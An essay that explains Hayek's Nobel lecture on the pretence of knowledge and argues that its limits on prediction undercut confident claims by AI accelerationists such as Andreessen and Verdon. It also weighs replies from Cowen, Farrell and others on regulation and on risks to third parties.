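# Hayek's Pretence of Knowledge as an Argument Against Confident AI Accelerationism

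## What did Hayek mean by the pretence of knowledge?

Accelerationism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that development should go as fast as possible because the result will be good. Opponents of AI regulation often draw on the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), who held that no central body can know enough to direct something as complicated as an economy. If he was right, the same lack of knowledge may be a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that faster AI will turn out well, depending on exactly what he claimed.

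Writers on AI already use Hayek to argue both for and against regulation. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) relies on him to reject the broad state regulation that the economist Daron Acemoglu has called for. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* uses the same reasoning against government control of the industry. Acemoglu (2023) also wants decentralisation, but thinks regulation may be the way to get it in the age of AI, which he describes as turning Hayek's argument "on its head".

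### The lecture and its target

Hayek shared the 1974 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with the Swede Gunnar Myrdal, who wanted wage and price controls to stop inflation. Hayek thought only a temporary rise in unemployment would stop it. Caldwell (2016) recounts in *Hayek's Nobel* that Hayek wrote his prize lecture in about two weeks on a trip to Japan and gave it in Stockholm on 11 December. He had meant to call it "The Dangers of the Scientistic Error". The title he settled on, "The Pretence of Knowledge", came from a book he had begun in 1961 and never finished, and most of the ideas came from his earlier papers. At the banquet the evening before the lecture, he told the guests that he would have advised against founding an economics prize, because it gives one person an authority that nobody in economics ought to have.

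Hayek (1974), in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, began with inflation, which he blamed on policies that most economists had recommended. He traced these policies to a single theory, that total employment moves with total spending on goods and services (aggregate demand), so a government can permanently secure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. This was the Keynesian view, though, as Caldwell notes, Hayek did not use the word "Keynesian". He granted that it was probably the only account of mass unemployment with strong statistical evidence behind it, but he still thought it was false.

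Hayek attributed unemployment to a mismatch between the goods people want and the goods that labour and machines are employed to produce. The mismatch arises when something, usually a monopoly or government price-fixing, distorts relative prices and wages. He argued that more spending cannot cure this for long. New money enters the economy at particular points and draws workers towards the demand it creates there, but their jobs last only while the money keeps growing at the same rate, or perhaps only while it grows ever faster. Once inflation stops accelerating, those jobs disappear. The policy therefore eventually causes the unemployment it was meant to prevent, and Hayek told his audience that much of this unemployment was by then inescapable.

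Hayek argued that economists preferred the wrong theory of unemployment because they could measure its terms. Governments collect figures on employment and spending, but nobody can measure how far today's prices and wages are from those at which every market would clear, because nobody knows what those would be. He complained that while physicists measure what a theory identifies as important, economists tend to treat whatever they can measure as important, and then proceed as though the rest had no effect. As a result, there can be better "scientific" evidence for a false theory than for a true one. He used the word "scientistic" for the habit of copying the procedures of physics into fields where they do not fit.

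Hayek offered no figures for his own account of unemployment, and by his own argument he could not have. He based it on everyday experience and expected few who followed the reasoning to dispute it, which is a weak test. He did say that a general rise in wages that caused no unemployment, with the money supply constant, would count against it. But his point about measurement does not depend on his being right about unemployment. Two totals can move together for years and still be a poor guide to policy if they do so because of something nobody is measuring.

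### Organised complexity

Hayek borrowed a distinction from Warren Weaver, an American mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, to explain why an economist must admit ignorance where a physicist would give a number. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, illustrates it with a billiard table. Classical mechanics predicts the path of one ball well and, with a surprising amount of extra work, the paths of two or three. For ten or fifteen balls, the work becomes unmanageable. With millions of balls on an enormous table, the problem gets easier again because statistical mechanics (the physics of averages over very many particles) applies. A physicist can't trace a particular ball, but can work out how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. A life insurer stays solvent in the same way, without knowing when any one customer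 will die.

The averages work only when the billiard balls move randomly. If the balls start in a row parallel to one rail and all move at right angles to the row, they never hit each other, and the averages are useless even though there are as many balls as before. Weaver called the random case disorganised complexity (Hayek wrote "unorganized") and contrasted it with organised complexity, where many factors depend on one another. His examples of organised complexity include what makes an evening primrose open when it does, what a gene is, and what the price of wheat depends on.

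Hayek placed economies, along with much of biology, in Weaver's class of organised complexity. The character of such a structure depends on what its elements are like, how common each kind is, and how they connect. Averages leave out the connections, so statistics cannot replace information about the individual elements. Predicting a specific event requires full information about every element.

Weaver was more hopeful than Hayek. He wrote that science must learn to handle organised complexity within fifty years, and he pointed to the new electronic computers and to the mixed teams of scientists who had worked on anti-submarine tactics during the war. Hayek adopted Weaver's classification but not his timetable. He expected computers to make the calculating easy. The difficulty, he thought, was finding the facts to put in, and this was "sometimes indeed insoluble". By 1998, when Weaver's fifty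 years ended, biologists could say a great deal about what a gene is but no one could calculate the price of wheat, so classifying a problem as one of organised complexity does not show how much of it science can solve.

### Pattern predictions

Hayek had worked out the general theory ten years before the lecture, in his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena". He described a complex phenomenon as an order that arises from many connected elements and keeps certain general features whatever the elements' particular values, as long as the overall structure lasts. He proposed measuring complexity by the smallest number of distinct variables a model needs to reproduce the characteristic pattern. Markets easily qualify as complex, as do minds, languages and living species, and Darwin's theory was one of his favourite examples of a theory of complex phenomena.

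An essay from the Civitas Institute likens large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) to the complex systems in Hayek's Nobel lecture, partly because small changes to their input or training can have large and unpredictable effects. This sensitivity is different from complexity in Hayek's sense, since a system with only three variables can have it. A better reason to think language models fit his definition is that they have billions of connected parameters.

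Hayek thought that people can usually predict only the pattern of such an order, meaning the general kind of order that will form under stated conditions, and not its particular details. His example was a ball game between a few people of about equal skill. An observer who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can find these things out, so science cannot predict the result, however well someone understands how each of them would affect play. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will quickly recognise which one is being played, and will know what sorts of action to expect and not to expect.

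The 1964 essay gives a more everyday example. If we tell a visitor that the rug in the study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders, the visitor doesn't learn the size, colour or arrangement of the shapes, but can still look at the rug and find that the description was wrong.

Economists have the same thing in their own equations. Léon Walras, a founder of mathematical economics in the nineteenth century, described a whole market as a set of simultaneous equations connecting the price and quantity of every good. A single market in textbook form (a simplification that is not Hayek's) is enough to see how this works. Suppose that at a price $p$ buyers want $a - bp$ units and sellers offer $c + dp$, with $b$ and $d$ positive. Supply equals demand at

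$$p^* = \frac{a - c}{b + d}$$

Someone who knows none of the four constants cannot calculate the price, but can still predict that it will rise if $a$ rises and that a legal maximum below $p^*$ will leave some buyers without goods. In the full system every good has its own equation, most of the equations depend on many prices at once, and the constants represent the tastes, stocks, skills and plans of everyone who trades. Anyone who knew all the constants could calculate every price. Vilfredo Pareto, another founder of the theory, called it "absurd" to suppose that we could collect the data. Hayek found the same idea in sixteenth-century Spanish schoolmen, who held that only God knows the mathematical price. He liked the algebra because it describes a pattern whose numbers are unknown, but he objected to attempts to find those numbers.

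In a later postscript to the 1964 essay, Hayek applied his argument to claims about cause and effect. We can state how one variable depends on another if we hold every other quantity in the system fixed, but that "law" holds only for one set of background values and changes whenever any of them does. The link between spending and employment seems to be a law of this kind. Economists observed it against one background of prices, wages and expectations, and the policy they based on it changed that background.

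Hayek stressed that pattern predictions can be false. If the players in what looked like football pick up the ball and run with it, the spectator has misjudged the game. Each prediction also holds only under certain conditions. Competition produces its characteristic results only among a fairly large number of people, and prices bring supply and demand together only in a market that functions well. Hayek made a pattern prediction himself in Stockholm, that unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. He predicted a kind of event and stated the condition for it, but gave no date, figure or industry. Without the condition, he would have been making the much stronger claim that unemployment would return whatever happened to inflation, and he had given no argument for that.

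Predictions of patterns are vaguer than predictions of particular events, so they are harder to refute. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science whom Hayek praised in the lecture, preferred theories that a few measurements could refute, so he thought a scientist should try the hypothesis that a planet's orbit is a circle before the hypothesis that it is an ellipse. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of that essay, describes Hayek as loosening this standard in return for insight, but questions whether he needed to. In chaotic systems, two almost identical starting points end up far apart, so no one can predict the exact state a long way ahead. But physicists can calculate where order gives way to disorder and check that boundary by measurement, so some patterns can be tested sharply once someone has worked out what to measure.

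### When the theory has gaps as well

In the lecture, Hayek mostly wrote as if economists had the right equations and lacked only the numbers. Scott Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, argues that Hayek's method also implies a deeper ignorance. He distinguishes a data problem, where no one can gather the facts needed to fill in the model, from a theory problem, where the model has gaps, so even complete data would not yield a precise prediction. In the one-market example, economists have a data problem if they don't know $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and a theory problem if they haven't noticed that the price also depends on a rival product. Scheall finds the idea implicit in a 1956 essay on specialisation, where Hayek remarked that hardly any event in society can be understood from within one discipline. Some of the missing factors may belong to no existing discipline.

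Scheall puts predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction of degree 1 rules out every possible event except one, and a statement of degree 0 rules out nothing. If a full explanation needs some large number $p$ of parameters, a scientist who knows all $p$ parameters and their values can make a prediction of degree 1. A scientist who knows all the parameters but none of their values can make a pattern prediction, whose degree is between 0 and 1. If the model leaves out one parameter, it describes only part of the pattern, and Scheall calls the result a partial pattern prediction. Each further omission removes more of the pattern, until the model has no empirical content and its degree is 0.

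Counting parameters is not enough, because some matter more than others. For example, an account of a slump that leaves out economics will miss more than one that leaves out a neighbouring subject. The scientist also needs to know how the parts connect, and how far those connections can change before the order becomes a different one or breaks down. There is no general way to rank a detailed model with little data against a simple model with plenty, because each rules out things that the other allows.

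The distinction matters most for an order that no one has seen before. A spectator at a familiar game has only the data problem, because they know the rules but not the state of the players' hearts and lungs. If the players are still inventing the rules, the spectator also has the theory problem, and may not be able to predict even the general kind of play.

Scheall also addresses the apparent contradiction between saying that knowledge of complex orders is always incomplete and saying that observations can refute theories about them. He argues that conclusive refutation isn't available in other sciences either, because a determined defender can always blame the instruments or add an assumption. Someone attached to the claim that all swans are white could dismiss reports of black ones by proposing that the Australian climate deceives bird watchers. For an observation to count against a theory,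 it is enough that the theory's prediction ruled it out. By the same reasoning, there is no sharp border between simple and complex sciences. Both problems affect all sciences to some extent, as Hayek accepted. Scheall derives his argument from Hayek's definitions and doesn't measure how ignorant anyone is in a given field, so a person who calls a subject "complex" still has to show how much a forecast about it can exclude.

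### Dispersed knowledge, and the gardener

Three decades earlier, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) had explained why the data problem arises in markets. The relevant facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory bits in the heads of separate people. Much of this is not scientific knowledge but "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place": a shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine stands idle. Statistics cannot convey it to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be decisive. So decisions must go to "the man on the spot", who can learn enough about the rest of the economy from prices. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise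 on tin or turn to substitutes, though no more than a handful know why. Hayek disagreed with the planners about who should plan. He favoured many separate people over one authority because together they use more knowledge than any one mind can hold.

A planner who tries to set the details of an economy will go wrong because the planner cannot know the facts, and because the planner's orders interfere with the process that was using them. Hayek did not object to general theory or to admitting ignorance, and said that he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to exact knowledge that was probably false. The pretence of knowledge is acting as if one knew a complex order exactly when one knows it only in general. Hayek most feared harm from people with power over others, and he worried that the public's faith in science would keep producing such people. He cited the attention that newspapers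 had given to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on population and resources.

Hayek ends the lecture by contrasting a craftsman, who shapes material to match the finished object he has in mind, with a gardener, who helps plants grow by "providing the appropriate environment" but cannot decide where each leaf will go. He wanted policy to resemble gardening, which still involves active intervention. Gardeners dig, prune and pull plants out by the root, but they don't control the details of the result. The comparison is less clear about where cultivation ends and craftsmanship begins, and people might disagree about which of the two a tax or a safety rule resembles. *Hayek Enriched by Complexity Enriched by Hayek* (2016) credits the contrast between designing and gardening as a forerunner of the modern study of complex adaptive systems, but adds that Hayek left most of his ideas without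 mathematical form, which makes them hard to model without ambiguity.

Hayek did not always hold to the position his lecture suggests. According to his old friend Gottfried Haberler, whose report Caldwell cites, Hayek accepted about six months after the Stockholm lecture that high unemployment and falling prices could sometimes set off a severe secondary deflation, and that governments should then respond with expansionary policy, which he had spent much of the lecture attacking.

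## What do accelerationists claim to know, and how does Hayek's argument apply to them?

Accelerationists agree with Hayek that planners cannot know enough to direct an economy. Most of what they believe about AI appears in two texts. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in 2022 by Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who writes online as "Beff Jezos", lists points from conversations among the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that defends accelerationism with ideas from physics, evolution and markets. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, names both Beff Jezos and Hayek among its "patron saints". The firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen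 and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation between its two founders.

Both men make general claims about how markets work, forecast particular outcomes, and judge what is worth having. Hayek's argument mainly casts doubt on the forecasts.

### Markets and dispersed information

Andreessen uses what he calls Hayek's Knowledge Problem against central planning. His version is close to what Hayek argued in 1945. It is a pattern claim, which implies that a planned economy will match supply to demand badly, but not which goods will run short or when. But Andreessen drops some of Hayek's qualifications. He writes that the centre "knows nothing", while Hayek thought a government could know general facts and use them to create good conditions for growth, as a gardener does for plants. Andreessen also writes that markets prevent monopolies, whereas Hayek counted monopolies among the causes of unemployment.

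In the *Notes*, Verdon gives a more detailed argument against central control. He says regulators rely on simple models of what a new rule will do and see only part of what is happening, and that their information becomes less accurate as it travels up the hierarchy. Even a government that could watch everyone all the time would fail, he argues, because no model that humans can read will capture so complicated a system. In Scheall's terms, he thinks regulators have both a data problem (missing information) and a theory problem (inadequate models). He concludes that many competing firms and institutions, each trying something different, will find the uses of a new technology better than a regulator would. This is also a pattern claim, because he doesn't say what they will find.

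Someone can accept all of this and still have no view on how fast AI development should go. Andreessen and Verdon are comparing two ways of running an economy, and the better one can still produce something harmful. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it. But if an AI product harms people who didn't buy or sell it, its price doesn't rise to reflect that harm unless a court or a law makes somebody pay.

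### Forecasts

Andreessen's best-known forecast is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. He might mean only that some people will die because a cure arrives later, which is probably true, as it would be of delaying almost any useful technology. Or he might mean that slowing AI will cause more deaths than it prevents. He needs this stronger claim to argue for speed, but to know it he would have to know roughly how many people AI will kill as well as how many it will save. He estimates neither number, and Fortune (2023) replied to him by asking about the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end".

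He also forecasts that the world's population can "quite easily" grow to 50 billion or more, about six times today's, and then grow further as people settle other planets. He reasons that technology creates abundance and that abundance leads to more people. But earlier in the manifesto he writes that developed societies are losing population all over the world. Those are the most abundant societies, so their decline counts against his claim that abundance leads to more people. He may mean only that the Earth could support 50 billion, but then he hasn't given a reason to expect that many people.

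Andreessen claims that a properly free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, since their time is better spent on what they do best. The principle explains why people would still have something to sell to the owners of very capable machines, but it doesn't determine what wage they would get for it.

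Andreessen's later statements make it hard to find an outcome he would accept as bad. In the manifesto, he claims that technology drives wages up. *Mr. „Tech-Optimist“ Marc Andreessen nennt Ängste vor KI-Arbeitsplatzverlusten „alles Fake“*, an article on the German-language site uncutnews.ch, reports that he wrote in January 2025 that if AI made wages collapse, productivity would soar and prices would fall to almost nothing, leaving people better off in that case too. This could be a legitimate argument by cases, but the second case depends on the price of everything that matters falling about as far as wages do. That includes housing and land, which AI cannot easily make more of.

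In April 2026, Marc Andreessen called accounts of AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. His evidence, according to uncutnews.ch, was that there were more than 67,000 vacancies for software developers, twice as many as in 2023. He attributed the rise partly to a recovery from high interest rates. If he is right about that, the vacancies are evidence against the claim that AI has already destroyed programming as a career, but they don't show that AI created the jobs.

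Verdon's most specific forecast in the *Notes* is that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning highly intelligent AI systems that have no conscious experience. He proposes that consciousness appears once an intelligence is large and layered enough, and claims that unconscious systems will lose out because conscious ones get more resources from their environment. Nobody has established either step. The *Notes* describe the link between scale and consciousness as "posited" and give no reason why having experiences would help a system obtain energy.

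### What counts as a good outcome

Hayek's argument doesn't directly refute judgements of value. Andreessen writes that it is better to be rich than poor, and that advancing technology is among the most virtuous things people can do. He could be right about both even if he can't predict the future. The argument can only show that he doesn't know which actions will make people rich.

Verdon's values are more unusual. He writes that the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life and follows the "will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations that capture more energy. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, he said that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, and that energy capture is a better measure of a civilisation's progress. Hsu raised the view that nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon replied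 that he understood why evolution had given people that preference, but that one should try to look at the whole process from outside.

This affects how much he has to predict. If "beneficial" means that civilisation will use more energy, he can forecast that acceleration will be beneficial without knowing what happens to anyone in particular. If it means that people will live better lives, he has to know much more. Most people who ask whether AI will turn out well mean the second, so an answer that uses the first doesn't help them.

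### Ignorant planners and a known future

Verdon writes that society is a chaotic system and that controlling it accurately is "practically impossible". In the same list he forecasts that adaptive societies will outperform static ones over long periods, that higher intelligence will win out, and that life will have to leave its biological form to spread to the stars. Weaver's millions of billiard balls are easier to predict than to control, but Verdon's case against regulators is that society is not like those balls, so the comparison would not support his forecasts. If human-readable models are too crude to tell a regulator what a rule will do in five years, Verdon needs to explain why his own human-readable model is good enough for the distant future. He tries to do this with the laws of thermodynamics and natural selection. The *Notes* also describe e/acc as "having faith" in the process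 of adaptation, which is a more modest claim than knowing where it leads.

Verdon said similar things on Manifold, where he called progress inevitable and said that things tend to get better in the long run, with fluctuations. He also said that nobody can estimate the reward people would give up by stopping AI now, and that people who fear AI cannot live with uncertainty, so they would rather fix on an outcome they can control. He compared them to someone made anxious by a water bottle at the edge of a table. But someone can be uncertain whether the bottle will fall and still move it. If Verdon can't estimate the reward, it is hard to see how he knows that it outweighs the risk.

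Verdon also told Hsu that people tend to bring about the futures they think about, which he calls "hyperstition". His examples include researchers who study dangerous viruses for fear of a pandemic and then let one leak. If he is right, there is a reason to talk cheerfully about AI, because doing so would make a good outcome more likely. But hyperstition would make society harder to forecast, since each prediction would change the thing predicted. Verdon does worry that one company or country might get AI far more capable than anyone else's, and he wants AI spread widely to prevent it. So he does not think every fast route ends well, and he is willing to say which conditions matter.

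Andreessen's manifesto contains the same kind of conflict. He writes that he and his allies are "not Utopians", and that they believe in testing ideas empirically and in leaving decisions to people with local knowledge. He ends with the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and that optimism is therefore a duty. Yet he also promises to explain to his opponents that their fears are unwarranted and that "the future is bright". If the future is open, he can't know that it is bright. Deutsch's remark might be read as an instruction to work for a good future rather than a forecast. The two passages would then fit together better, but the instruction would apply just as well to someone who tests AI systems slowly for the sake of a good future.

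Andreessen defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wants it to ensure that Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the theory that technological advances speed up further advances, continues to hold. Hayek's gardener, by contrast, prepares the soil without promising that the plants will grow for ever. Andreessen names "the limits of growth" among the ideas he opposes, which Hayek might have liked. But his figure of 50 billion people is also a confident long-range forecast about population and resources, and it differs from the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* mainly in its optimism.

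Andreessen holds other people to the standards of a forecast when he accuses them of murder, and he can't fairly make that accusation based only on a hope. His manifesto's claims should therefore meet those standards too, even though most of them begin with "we believe" and might be read as a declaration of faith.

### The symmetry argument

The symmetry argument is that the limits on knowledge that Hayek described apply to people who confidently expect good from AI as much as to people who want to direct it. The version that follows is a reconstruction. Its premises about knowledge are Hayek's, but he did not apply them to the speed of AI development, and Tyler Cowen and Henry Farrell, the critics who come closest to the argument, don't set it out in steps.

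1. The effects of AI on society are a complex phenomenon.
2. The most that anyone can know in advance about a complex phenomenon is a pattern prediction.
3. The claim that speeding up AI will be beneficial says more than a pattern prediction can.
4. Therefore nobody knows that speeding up AI will be beneficial.

Accelerationists can hardly deny that the effects of AI are complex, because they rely on the complexity of society when they argue against regulators. Andreessen gave an example of this complexity on Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026. According to Common Dreams, he said that if AI makes programmers four times as productive, one might expect them to work a quarter of the hours, but almost all of them are working longer than ever. The simple calculation was wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. Because AI is new, economists may also not yet know which factors matter,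 which would add Scheall's theory problem to the data problem.

Hayek's general limit on prediction is less secure than it looks in the numbered version. He claimed only that people can *usually* predict no more than patterns, he didn't measure how often they do better, and in some fields Weaver's optimism has proved right. It is therefore safer to read the limit as a claim about what anyone can predict with present methods. An accelerationist could still answer that claim by presenting a method that works.

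An accelerationist should attack the claim that predicting benefit goes beyond a pattern prediction. "Speeding up AI will be beneficial" gives only a direction, with no date or figure. Pattern predictions can also give directions, as in the one-market example, where the price rises with $a$ (the demand at a price of zero).

But suppose that a new technology makes buyers want more of the good and also makes sellers able to supply more of it, so that $a$ and $c$ both rise. The price then changes by

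$$\Delta p^* = \frac{\Delta a - \Delta c}{b + d}$$

Whether the price rises or falls depends on whether demand or supply has risen more, and someone who doesn't know the numbers can't tell. That person can still predict that more units of the good will be sold, because higher demand and higher supply both increase the quantity. So even when the equations are right, general knowledge gives the direction of a change only if the causes all push the same way. Otherwise, one also needs to know their sizes.

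Faster AI progress brings cures sooner, but it also brings forward whatever harm people can do with AI and leaves less time to learn how to prevent it. We can predict with some confidence that people will use more AI as it gets cheaper and better, but to say that the total effect will be good, we need at least a rough idea of the sizes of the gains and losses. The claim that faster AI will be beneficial looks like a pattern prediction because it doesn't state those sizes, but it depends on them.

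Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the people who create a technology keep only about 2% of the economic value it creates, and the other 98% goes to the rest of society. These percentages describe how people divide the gains, so they don't measure any harm the technology also causes.

An accelerationist could repair the forecast by showing that the gains from speed are always larger than the losses, or that the losses don't grow with speed. Verdon appeals to physics and evolution to support this, and Andreessen to the record of markets. A general theory that worked would predict whether the gains outweigh the losses overall, and the forecast would then be a real pattern prediction. The numbered argument has no force against someone with such a theory, but whether Verdon's or Andreessen's is good enough is a separate question.

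Accelerationists could also add a condition to their prediction. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Henry Farrell (2023), a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, describes one from *Power and Progress*, a book by Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson. Employers have often used new factory technology to monitor workers and get more out of them, and the gains spread only where workers could organise and find allies. Farrell contrasts this with the belief that technology more or less automatically leads to a better world. "AI will benefit most people if they have enough bargaining power" is a pattern prediction of the type Hayek approved of, and it may be true or false. It does not imply that faster AI development is better, since speed might weaken that bargaining power.

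### Three conclusions of different strength

The numbered argument shows that nobody knows that acceleration will be beneficial, and people may want to draw at least three further conclusions from it.

*Confidence is unwarranted.* This follows almost at once from the symmetry argument if we add that nobody should be sure of something that nobody is in a position to know. It rules out Andreessen's accusation of murder and Verdon's claim that progress is inevitable, but not the view that AI will *probably* turn out well. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, debated Verdon in April 2026, defending "d/acc" (defensive or decentralised acceleration). a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises his position as wanting to accelerate carefully or risk losing control, and Verdon's as holding that "progress is the only path forward". The symmetry argument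 gives no reason to reject Buterin's position, since he doesn't claim to know that speed will turn out well.

The four steps above don't show that there is no presumption in favour of speed. A presumption is a starting point that stands until someone gives a good reason to abandon it, and people can have one without any forecast. They might think that everyone should be free to build what they like unless it clearly harms others, or that governments abuse the power to stop them. Hayek himself favoured leaving decisions to individuals because no one could foresee the results. To rule out a presumption for speed, one would have to show that none of these reasons is strong enough in the case of AI, and that the long record of useful technology doesn't make the next one likely to be useful. The four steps contain no argument for either claim.

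*Caution is required.* This conclusion needs still more premises. If "slowing down" replaces "speeding up" in the numbered argument, the same reasoning shows that nobody knows that slowing AI will be beneficial, so ignorance alone doesn't favor either one. An argument for caution must add that the possible losses from haste are worse than the losses from delay, or harder to undo. It also needs a rule for deciding what to do when the probabilities are unknown, and a reason to think that governments can slow AI without doing the kind of damage that Hayek expected from planners. Each of these is open to dispute.

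A doctor who doesn't know whether a new drug works shouldn't promise the patient a cure. Whether she should prescribe it depends on how ill the patient is, what other treatments there are, and whether the side effects stop when the patient stops taking it. She can't work out any of these from not knowing whether the drug works. People who use Hayek against accelerationists sometimes conclude that we shouldn't go ahead with AI because nobody can know it will turn out well, without noticing that they have skipped questions like these. Accelerationists make the same mistake when they go from "you can't know it will be bad" to "so we should go ahead".

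### Cowen and Farrell

The economist Tyler Cowen came close to the symmetry argument in *Austrian economics and AI scaling*, a November 2024 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The post was about scaling laws, the patterns by which AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. Cowen wrote that he had never been much persuaded by the "AI doomsters" or the "AI utopians", since both seemed to him to have a "pre-Hayekian understanding of knowledge".

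Cowen's reason differs from the one in the numbered argument. For Hayek and the economists who followed him, knowledge is how the parts of a system fit together. It is uneven and can't be measured on a single scale, so Cowen thinks it makes little sense to call something "3x smarter" than before. He admitted that he lacked the technical background to contradict the scaling laws, but he doubted whether they measured how much the models' knowledge matters to society. He liked the British investor Matt Clifford's remark that "there is no AI-shaped hole in most organizations", meaning that few organisations have a gap that an AI system could simply fill.

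This is a good objection to people who predict utopia or extinction by extending a graph of intelligence. It is weaker against someone who fears or hopes for one particular ability. A person who worries that AI will help terrorists make a virus doesn't need to think that intelligence has a single scale, only that AI will get good at that task, and tests can show whether it is. The same goes for someone who expects AI to discover antibiotics.

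Cowen remained optimistic about AI progress, and his method is a decent example of pattern prediction. He compared the AI industry with Renaissance Florence and eighteenth-century German music. Each had many rival creators, knowledgeable audiences, new technologies, varied sources of money and a strong belief that the work mattered. Where these conditions hold, he expects something remarkable, though he cannot say what. He accepted that others might dispute whether these conditions hold in AI. He was forecasting how lively and productive the field would be, and one can expect a great deal of AI progress without expecting all of it to be good. Separately, he had argued in 2023 that people should go ahead with AI even though nobody can foresee the result.

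Farrell uses a different part of Hayek's work, his history of the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian writer of the early nineteenth century. Saint-Simon wanted a religion of progress led by a "Council of Newton", with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Hayek called this the "religion of the engineers" and enjoyed describing how it broke up into quarrelling sects. In *The Religion of the Engineers*, Farrell compares a passage Hayek quoted from a Saint-Simonian journal, about humanity's destiny to exploit and modify nature, with Andreessen's boast that "the lightning works for us". Although the earlier believers worshipped the state and the later ones worship markets, Farrell argues that in both cases a grand vision of the future lets a small elite ignore the disagreements and complications of the present. He repeated the criticism in *No Exit Opportunities*, a 2024 essay for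 American Affairs, and extended it to e/acc's hope for a "technocapital singularity".

In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay for The Economist, Farrell extended the comparison to people who fear that superhuman AI will destroy humanity. He described the two camps as rival sects that both grew out of science fiction. One of his examples is the musician Grimes, who called for AI policy to be set by a council of the heads of the main AI companies and others who understand the technology. Her proposal sounds very like the Council of Newton.

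Farrell's comparison of accelerationism to a religion is mostly about how accelerationists think and whose interests their thinking serves, and it doesn't show that their beliefs are false. His argument in the American Affairs essay bears more directly on their forecasts. He draws on the social theorist Ernest Gellner, who thought that modern free societies came about partly by luck, through a balance between state and civil society that might easily not have appeared. If so, centuries of technological progress depended on political conditions that progress doesn't guarantee. Andreessen describes an "upward spiral" that has run for hundreds of years and expects it to continue forever. Hayek's warning about "laws" that hold only against one background applies here. If very capable AI changes who holds power, the past few centuries may be a poor guide to what comes next.

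Farrell acknowledges that Hayek's work does not wholly support the critics. Hayek suggested that wealthy elites should guide the progress of a system that looks decentralised. Founders and investors who think they should shape the world with AI can find support for that in his work, whatever he would have thought of their forecasts.

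## Does the argument apply to people who only ask to be left alone?

Near the end of the Nobel lecture, Hayek saw "little objection" to overconfident researchers attempting the impossible in the physical sciences, since their experiments might still turn up something new. But in society, he thought, a mistaken belief that some power will do good is likely to give an authority "a new power to coerce other men". Even if that power is not bad in itself, using it would probably interfere with the market and other orders that help people without anyone having designed them.

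Accelerationists can claim the same leniency. A start-up that trains a model with its investors' money gives no orders to anyone outside the company. If its founders are wrong about the future, the investors lose their money and everyone else learns from the failure. A regulator who is wrong makes other people follow a mistaken rule.

Farrell's American Affairs essay contains a good example, although he uses it to criticise Silicon Valley. PayPal's founders hoped their online payment service might displace the US dollar, and one of them, Peter Thiel, later admitted that they hadn't really understood how international currencies work. That was a clear pretence of knowledge, but people who preferred dollars could ignore the founders' theory, and people who signed up got a convenient way to pay for things online.

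The objection doesn't refute the symmetry argument's conclusion, because it doesn't show that founders know where AI is heading. But founders who force nothing on anyone may not need to know that.

Hayek's remark covers less than accelerationists need, however. He was talking about experiments in physical science, he hedged ("one might even feel"), and he didn't discuss experiments that hurt bystanders. Training a model is fairly close to laboratory work, but releasing it to millions of people changes how they work, study and commit crimes, so the release happens in what Hayek called the social field. Still, the danger he named there was coercion, and releasing a product doesn't coerce anyone. The passage therefore favours accelerationists if their products affect only the people who choose them, and if they want the state only to leave them alone.

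### Risks to people who never agreed

Andreessen defends markets by saying that a willing buyer meets a willing seller, and either both benefit or no sale happens. He leaves out everyone else. Suppose that a sale gives the buyer and seller a combined gain of $G$, and that with probability $p$ the product causes other people a loss of $L$. The buyer and seller will go ahead whenever $G$ is positive, but on average the sale does more good than harm only if

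$$G > pL$$

A company that releases a powerful model has in effect decided for outsiders that $pL$ is small enough. If nobody knows $p$ or $L$, the company is acting on knowledge it doesn't have, and outsiders bear part of the harm if it is wrong. This isn't coercion in the lecture's sense, because the outsiders don't have to obey anyone. But the company has a weaker claim to be left alone when its actions may harm other people.

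An accelerationist can reply that ordinary commerce constantly imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. A delivery van may hit a pedestrian who ordered nothing, and a plane may crash into the house of someone who isn't on board. If imposing any risk without consent were wrong, we would have to ban vans and planes, and probably restaurants, since a customer can catch a stomach bug there and pass it on at work. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that imposed risk is always wrong, but an accelerationist who uses it to defend AI must also show that the risks of AI are similar enough to these.

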